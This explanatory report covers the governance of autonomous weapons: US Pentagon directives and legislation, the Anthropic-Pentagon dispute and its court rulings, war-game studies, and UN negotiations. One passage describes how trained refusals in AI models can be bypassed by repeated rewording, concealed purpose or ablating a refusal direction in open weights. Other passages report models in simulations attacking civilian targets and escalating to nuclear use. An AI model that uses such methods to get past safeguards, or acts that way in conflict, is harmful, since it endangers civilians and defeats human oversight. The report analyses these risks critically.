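Under the directive, testing must show that weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. It must also show that they complete attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and has the under secretary for research oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. Without a figure, a tester cannot tell whether 300 trials without a failure are enough or whether the weapon needs 3,000.

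If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. A separate legal review is still required, but the three officials would no longer have to confirm that it had been done.

### How well the Pentagon follows its own rules

The Pentagon seldom discloses how it applies the directive to particular weapons, but an October 2026 GAO audit gives some idea of how it manages military AI more broadly. The GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, some of the ten were at an early stage,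 and not all were weapons, so these answers don't show how often its weapons break the rules. The answers about monitoring matter because monitoring after fielding is the main way to discover that battlefield conditions differ from the tests.

The office responsible for the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to help parts of the department share solutions did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

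### The changes of 2026

The unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 goes further than the directive by anticipating that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any. Doctrine guides the staff who plan attacks but does not approve weapons, so such systems would still have to go through the directive's process.

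President Trump ordered a revision of that process on 5 June. His National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The memorandum also revoked some Biden administration restrictions on using AI in national security, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* explains.

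A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. The letter, Gallego (2026), quotes the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asks what would prevent attacks on American troops and on civilians in host countries. Gallego also warned that an enemy might trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces. Safety testing would miss this danger unless the testers played an enemy trying to make the weapon hit the wrong target.

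The 90 days ended on 3 September. The new directive was still not public at the end of that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report. Press coverage up to early December contained no sign of a revised version, though the Pentagon could have finished it without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can say what a revision would contain.

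Congress may turn part of the policy into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee completed a draft of the annual defence bill that would codify the senior review and spell out what human judgment requires. Weapons would have to allow operators to supervise them, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive permits autonomous weapons that nobody supervises after launch, but the bill could rule out a munition that searches beyond its operator's radio range, depending on how officials read the final wording.

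The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so they could reveal a problem before many people die from it. But the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, and this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee's draft becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto. Its autonomy rules largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. After the Democrats' victory in the November elections, Reed is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He could propose the rules again if Congress drops them from this year's bill.

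The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to field these weapons faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project's leaders plan to use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand. Combat provides realistic trials, but units can count the tanks they destroy more easily than the lorries they hit by mistake behind enemy lines. A weapon with a low recognition threshold could therefore appear to perform best.

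### British and Chinese policy

Britain's position resembles the American one. Its 2022 defence AI policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so a human need not approve every strike. Article 36 also makes legal review a treaty obligation for Britain. Earlier British doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand a commander's higher-level intent. No existing weapon could do that, so ministers could easily say that Britain had no autonomous weapons. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a workable definition.

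China told the UN talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It described such weapons very narrowly, with features that included being impossible to stop once started and killing regardless of the conditions or the target. The munition in the example would fall outside this description if it had a working stop command. China is also a party to Additional Protocol I, but it has published little about how it reviews weapons. Outsiders can read the American directive and find gaps in it, but they have far less material for judging Chinese practice.

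### Who answers for a wrongful killing

A weapon that has passed every test and review can still kill the wrong people. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it may then be unfair to blame anyone, a problem now known as the responsibility gap. He thought that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, because those who die are owed at least that much respect.

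Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the machine's limits, and they can't foresee everything a learning machine will do. The commander neither chose the target nor could have predicted it. Blaming the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer and so nobody can really punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, who are not fully responsible for what they do and whose adult commanders don't fully control them.

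Sparrow had in mind machines that learn from experience and act for their own reasons, but the munition in the example is much simpler. Its commander can't know which vehicle it will hit, but can know that about half of its flags in the large area will be wrong. It is fair to blame a commander who chooses to launch it there anyway.

Criminal law covers part of this. Command responsibility, in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates they failed to control. It fits munitions poorly because a munition can't commit a crime. A prosecutor would do better to treat the commander as the attacker and the munition as the weapon. The prosecutor would generally have to prove that the commander intended the harm or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who knew the error rates and still sent 100 munitions over areas like the large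 one would struggle to claim they didn't know that wrong strikes would follow.

A commander who sends one munition into the smaller area takes roughly an 8% risk of a wrong strike. If the munition hits a bus, the commander has probably not committed a war crime under the Rome Statute. Many lawyers read Additional Protocol I as also covering recklessness, so it might apply to a commander who never asked about the error rates. Responsibility is even harder to assign when the target changes after launch. Just Security points out that it is unclear whether a commander is responsible if a swarm sent against a tank formation breaks the law while hunting the tanks after they scatter.

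A state can be held responsible without anyone identifying a guilty individual. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation when they violate the law, so it can't avoid responsibility by blaming software. But victims seldom have a court where they can sue a foreign state, and Sparrow could reply that when a state pays compensation, no one has necessarily accepted blame.

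Victims might instead sue the manufacturer over a faulty design. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision protects military contractors who followed reasonably precise, government-approved specifications and warned the government of dangers they knew about. A manufacturer who disclosed the munition's 2% error rate would have a good defence. The buyer could instead make the manufacturer liable in the contract, for example by requiring it to pay if the error rate is higher in the field than in the tests. This would give the manufacturer a reason to test honestly, though it would compensate the army rather than the victims.

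Suppose everyone took care: the testers ran thousands of realistic trials, the lawyers set sensible conditions, and the commander chose a quiet area, but the munition still hit a bus. One can call this an accident, like a death from a shell with a faulty fuse. Sparrow then has to explain why someone must be to blame for a machine's mistake but not for a faulty fuse. He can answer that a fuse doesn't select targets. That answer is persuasive for a machine that makes its own decisions, but much less so for software that mislabels a picture.

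People often escape blame even when humans made every decision. The US military punished nobody for the Kabul drone strike or the destruction of the F/A-18. Autonomous weapons spread the decisions more widely, among the people who set the recognition threshold, approved the tests, signed the legal review, drew the search area and launched the weapon. Records can show who did what, so the Senate draft's requirement to keep them matters. An investigator would need the software version, the threshold, the boundary and the error rates the commander saw. A loitering munition destroys its own copy of this information when it strikes, so the army would have to save it before launch. Jamming could still prevent the army from receiving any record of the weapon's last few minutes.

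## Restrictions that AI companies place on military use

Soldiers, officials and weapons makers can write control rules, and some now come from companies that sell language models. These models are programs trained on huge amounts of text, and they can answer questions, write software, analyse images and operate other programs.

A language model would probably not steer the munition in the invented example. But it could turn a commander's typed order into a target profile and a search area, or replace the operator who has 23 seconds to check each flag. The company that made the model might object to the model approving strikes without human review.

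### Training, screening and contract terms

A company can train its model to refuse certain requests, run separate software that screens requests, or forbid certain uses in a contract. Anthropic does all three with the commercial version of its model, Claude, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of the company's lawsuits against the Pentagon.

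Trained-in behaviour is part of the model, so it works even on a classified network with no connection to the company. Changing it takes more training. A customer who can only send requests to the model has to ask the company for another version or different settings. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

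Training makes a refusal likely but not certain. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests to approve a strike, and the user rewords the request after each refusal. If the answers are independent, 20 attempts will produce at least one approval 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The user can also conceal the purpose. The request "Is the vehicle in this photograph a tank?" looks the same whether an analyst is counting tanks or a munition will attack if the answer is yes.

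Screening software checks requests to an AI model and the model's answers, and can block either. Whoever runs the computers controls the software. Anthropic can intervene when customers misuse the commercial version of Claude. Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies, has only a monitor that gives each request a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

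A contract can set terms for what the customer does with the model's answers. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Normally, both sides must agree to change such terms. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not see the Pentagon's requests, so it would have learned of a breach only if someone told it. It could then have sued or withheld the next version of the model, but the copy already on the Pentagon's systems would have kept working.

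A company has even less control over a model it releases openly. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and run it without any screening software. They can also remove the refusals it was trained to give. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended largely on one pattern in each model's internal activity. Suppressing that pattern stopped most refusals and did little harm to the model's other abilities.

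A licence still applies after a model is downloaded, but it is hard to enforce. Meta's licence for its open Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used Llama to build a chatbot for military intelligence. Meta called this use unauthorised but could not take back copies already downloaded. Days later Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

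### What Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

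Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. He argued that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power such weapons and that the necessary guardrails do not yet exist. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability. He did not call for a permanent ban, and wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence.

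Under Amodei's definition, Anthropic would not have let Claude approve strikes for the ten munitions with nobody watching. It is less clear whether the definition would cover the weapon if a human were on the loop, able to abort each attack. Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. He did not say in his statement how low a model's error rate would have to be for it to be reliable enough.

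In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that "operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the Pentagon objected to a supplier making that decision. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

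### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as applying only when customers used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

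Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, had set out the reasons in a memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. Two days later he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

Lin found little support for the memo. Anthropic had presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. It can change Claude's behaviour there only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to a restriction, but Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in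 operations. The Pentagon still had reason to dislike the suggestion, because a missile takes seven seconds to cross a ship's defences, which is too short a time to get a company's permission by phone.

The government later focused its argument on updates, saying that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a new version of Claude. Testing can reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because a model that refused only in rare circumstances might pass. The same is true of other companies' models. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, and relied instead on its distrust of Anthropic.

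### Two rulings under two laws

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation went beyond the law Hegseth had used, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Her ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

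Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed that designation separately. In April the court refused to suspend it while the case continued, citing "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

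The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, published by myMotherLode. They also did not dispute Lin's conclusions, which concerned a different law.

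Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The concern is reasonable, because people could die if a language model had to approve each shot against incoming drones and refused halfway through an attack. But almost every AI company trains its models to refuse something, so on the majority's reading the law could cover many of the Pentagon's other suppliers, and the defence secretary would have wide discretion over which of them to exclude. The ruling also discourages companies from training restrictions into their models, the only kind of restriction that keeps working on a classified network without the customer's cooperation.

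On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

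There was no public sign of a decision by early December. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI published part of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. Under the contract, the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

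The second quotation limits the first. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so the contract forbids little that Pentagon policy allows. OpenAI argues that the contract holds the Pentagon to the standards in force at signing, which would matter if the revised directive is weaker. OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It runs its models only in the cloud, not on weapons, and controls its screening software. It also keeps staff with security clearances involved. A model in the cloud can't guide a drone that has lost its radio link, but it could still choose targets before launch.

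According to Lin's order, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. He runs a rival company, and outsiders can't check how well the screening works on a classified network.

In April 2026, Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon that allows "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information. The agreement reportedly says that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". As in the Pentagon's directive, "appropriate" sets no fixed level of control, so a human who watches and can abort an attack may provide enough oversight. The agreement reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires it to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. That would give the Pentagon a say in how the system screens requests, as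 well as in the contract terms. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also accepted all lawful uses, according to press reports in February.

### Suppliers or elected officials

The government's argument doesn't depend on showing that Claude is reliable. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. An army that plans around a model needs to know that the model will work in wartime.

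Company policies can also change without a public vote. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations.

But "any lawful use" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because American law does not ban them and the Pentagon writes the policy that governs them, which it was revising during the court fight. A company may also know better than its customer where its model fails, and a manufacturer that considers its product unfit for a purpose has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other suppliers, and he offered to help it switch.

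The government could therefore have insisted on its terms and bought from another supplier. Much of the litigation concerned the penalties the government imposed in addition to ending the contract. Because other suppliers are available, one company's refusal can do little. It may delay an autonomous weapon that depends on that company's model, but it does not affect a weapon like Harpy, which needs no language model, or an army that downloads an open model.

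### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have tested language models in war games, mostly as national leaders or commanders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or gave way, though the models sometimes reduced the violence.

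These results are weak evidence of how often a model would start a real nuclear war. The models may have treated the exercise as a game, and their choices harmed nobody. Simulated accidents also made some actions more severe than the model had chosen. Payne did not run the same games with human players, so the results can't show whether people would have been more cautious.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) is more relevant to autonomous weapons because it tested how models choose targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 took part in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions. All three models attacked civilian objects. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the conflicts continued. The average simulated casualty value of their strikes rose from 16.5 in the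 early turns to 27.7 in the later ones.

These models worked from written scenarios, so poor cameras can't explain the attacks on civilian objects. The experiment supports Amodei's doubts about giving such models authority over strikes, at least for the versions it tested. Newer models may do better or worse. An army could also give a model stricter instructions, or use ordinary software to block strikes on anything outside a list of lawful targets.

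The difference between Llama and Gemini suggests that an army's choice of supplier could affect how many civilians die. Safety training probably matters too. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five tended to escalate, and the most erratic and violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. A customer who removes a model's refusals might therefore also make it more likely to escalate.

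None of these experiments tested whether a model can recognise a combine harvester in a blurred image from a diving munition. The operator in the invented example needs that ability, and a model that was cautious in every war game could still approve the strike on the harvester.

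## The international negotiations

A company can restrict only its own customers, and an army that dislikes the restrictions can switch suppliers. A treaty could bind an army regardless of which software it bought, if its government joined. Governments have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

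### From a proposed moratorium to a draft text

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked all states to suspend the testing, production and use of what he called lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. He accepted that a machine would not kill out of revenge or panic, but doubted that software could make some of the judgements the law of war requires. States did not adopt his moratorium.

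States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in informal meetings from 2014 and in the Group of Governmental Experts from 2017. In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles, which affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The principles are not binding and don't prohibit any particular weapon. Six years later, the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) interviewed officials from every UN regional group and found that states still disagreed about definitions, the type of regulation and how to proceed.

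In 2023 the parties gave the Group three years to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a code of practice, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could still work on the same text. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" between sessions. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Group spent 30 days in formal meetings on it.

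The UN General Assembly can vote, so no single state can block it. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in each of these years:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 163 states backed a new text, which the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. These resolutions put political pressure on governments but do not bind them.

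Support shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that favour a legally binding instrument. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 that supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. A year earlier, 42 states had declared themselves ready to do so, according to Reaching Critical Will. Counts of 163 and 76 supporters may both be correct, because they measure support for different commitments.

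### The December 2025 draft

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS combines prohibitions on some weapons and uses with requirements for the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon in three situations:

- The weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason.
- Its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as IHL requires in the circumstances.
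- Its users direct it at civilians or civilian objects.

Existing law already forbids all of this, whatever the weapon. The rule about anticipating and limiting effects would still be useful because it makes a weapon's legality depend on where and how an army uses it. The commander in the invented example could defend a launch over the smaller area much more easily than one over the large one. The draft sets no acceptable error rate, so lawyers could disagree about every area in between.

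States would also have to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could, however, keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair took this exception from the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Critics objected that he had left out that treaty's reporting duties. An army could therefore keep illegal weapons by calling them training equipment, without disclosing how many it had.

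For weapons that remain legal, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It says people should assess the legal obligations within a responsible chain of command, with due regard for ethics. They should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and provide for deactivation or self-destruction. Other provisions cover legal reviews, realistic testing, training, automation bias and accountability.

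Much of this is a recommendation, because the draft uses the word "should". The draft also has no inspection clause. Each state would investigate its own incidents through "effective internal mechanisms".

### What changed by September

The Group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026. This table compares the December draft with that report, as the chair, delegates and Human Rights Watch described it:

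| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that users cannot anticipate or limit | Explicit ban on use | No clear ban, according to Brazil |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | Duty to refrain if nobody could use the weapon lawfully | No such clause |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular IHL" | International law applicable in armed conflict |
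| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Types of target | "Military objects" only | Limit already absent from the July draft |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without a human | Limits missing, according to France |
| Review of modified weapons | Review of changes with a significant impact | No agreement, according to the United States |
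| Design and development | Rules apply to both, as well as to use | No reference to either |

On 3 September, the chair explained why he had cut the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in it because that is treaty language, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He therefore left the subject to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut, and Armenia would have liked the text to cover transfers and the risk of weapons reaching someone other than the intended buyer.

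Brazil complained that the adopted text also lacked the references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which it said had been in every earlier version. But the December draft did not contain them, and Acheson reports that observers had noticed this in January. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the references returned in the July draft, together with explainability. They were removed again before adoption.

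In their place, the chair said, the report contains a requirement that people can understand an autonomous weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is easier to satisfy, since a commander who knows that the munition "sometimes attacks the wrong vehicle" understands it in a general way. A predictability requirement would give someone a reason to check whether the 2% error rate from the tests still holds in the field. A traceability requirement would mean keeping a record that an investigator could use to work out why the munition hit a bus.

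The December draft's limit on types of target was already weaker than the ICRC wanted. The ICRC cites that draft as an example of earlier versions that restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", but the draft says only "military objects". A commander might argue that a civilian bus full of soldiers is temporarily a military object, whereas the ICRC's wording would exclude it as a target.

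Human Rights Watch says the change narrowed the applicable law to IHL alone. The chair and Brazil described the adopted standard as international law applicable in armed conflict, which is broader. When the United States proposed similar wording during the session, Norway understood it to include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war.

It is also unclear how much remains of the rule against a weapon changing its own mission. France listed limits on such changes among the missing elements, but Türkiye, speaking hours before adoption, referred to a paragraph on mission parameters. The provision on legal reviews seems to have become firmer. In December, it was that states "should" review new weapons, but Türkiye's statement, in an automatic United Nations transcript, lists the paragraph on reviews among those that use "must". Türkiye added that each state would review weapons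 under its own existing obligations, so states outside Additional Protocol I may not have to do anything new.

### A dispute over word order

The adjective in "human judgement and control" naturally applies to both nouns, but in "control and human judgement" it applies only to the second, so a reader could conclude that a machine may exercise control. Pakistan raised this objection, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both words.

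The United States had gone further in March. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that it refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Varella connects the refusal with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in the weeks before the session, but the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 has required human "judgment" rather than control since 2012.

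Other supporters of the new word order had practical reasons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the debate, Britain argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that keep a weapon lawful. A geofence, for example, controls a munition in flight even though nobody is operating it. On this view, the law requires a human to make the legal judgement, which technical and organisational measures then put into effect. Israel worried that applying one adjective to both words would suggest continuous human supervision.

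Norway answered that people must exercise judgement, by interpreting the law and applying it to the facts, and must also be able to direct and limit the weapon so that it behaves as they decided. Pakistan wanted judgement to come first because it determines what the law requires, while control carries out the decision. It also pointed out that people who set a boundary or a time limit are exercising control, so "human control" does not imply that someone must steer the weapon.

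The two sides were closer than they appeared, since both accepted indirect control. The final report puts "control" first but, according to French and Italian descriptions, also recognises that humans exercise it, directly or indirectly. This makes it hard to claim that a machine can control itself under the report.

A less visible dispute, over when humans must assess whether an attack is lawful, matters more for the munition in the example. The chair had proposed that humans may exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" that the use will comply with the law. Norway read this as accepting a decision made before launch, although Additional Protocol I requires constant care and therefore a fresh assessment when circumstances change. Suppose the commander counts 16 civilian vehicles and launches at 10:00, and a column of refugees enters the area at 10:10. On the reading that worried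 Norway, the commander has already met the requirement, whereas Norway wanted the commander to be able to respond to the refugees' arrival.

Israel disliked the same clause for the opposite reason, fearing that it might require a human determination for each use, which Israel said IHL does not demand. Singapore had objected that acting on judgements throughout an operation would mean constant control. Norway replied that a person needs this ability only when the law requires a judgement. That answer is reasonable for a 30-minute search but less useful for an air-defence crew with seven seconds.

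Participants also disagreed about whether the listed measures were mandatory. The ICRC considered all of them necessary. Israel wanted to introduce them as examples that apply "where appropriate". Norway praised the chair's wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Such wording helps diplomats reach consensus, but it postpones the disagreement until an army uses a weapon without one of the measures.

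### What states and campaigners want

Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law applies fully to these weapons, that they could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It wants the CCW to remain a forum for discussion and considers talks elsewhere counterproductive.

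Israel also regards existing IHL as sufficient and does not accept human control as a separate legal rule. This position has some merit, because an army that knowingly sends the munition over a crowded road already risks breaking the law. But existing law doesn't set an acceptable error rate or a maximum search area, or require armies to keep records, so two armies can interpret it very differently.

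Türkiye opposes any step towards a binding instrument. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but customary law can bind states that never signed the relevant treaty, and states sometimes cite widely accepted documents as evidence of such law. Türkiye therefore put on record that the word "must" in the report creates no new duties for it and does not prove that such customary law exists.

The United States praised the report's definition and its paragraphs on control and judgement. It asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings each year and expert subgroups, because it thought legal and technical issues needed more detailed work. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply IHL to these weapons. Such exchanges could reveal useful practices, though states would be unlikely to disclose their failures.

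China welcomed the report and wanted the next mandate to be acceptable to everyone. Press reports in November listed China among the states open to a new protocol. That openness may commit China to little, since the ban it supported in 2018 applied to a very narrow class of weapons, and in 2026 it opposed limits on duration and area.

Austria fears that without common rules each country will develop its own interpretation of the law. It argued in September that only negotiations with a clear aim, not more discussion, could resolve the remaining disagreements. Brazil called a simple extension of the talks unacceptable. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in November that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

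The ICRC wants states to negotiate a treaty in 2027 with rules that add to existing law. Its proposed ban on weapons that target people would cover any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording taken from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The ban would apply to weapons "designed or used" this way, so an army could not avoid it by loading a "person" profile into a munition built to attack tanks.

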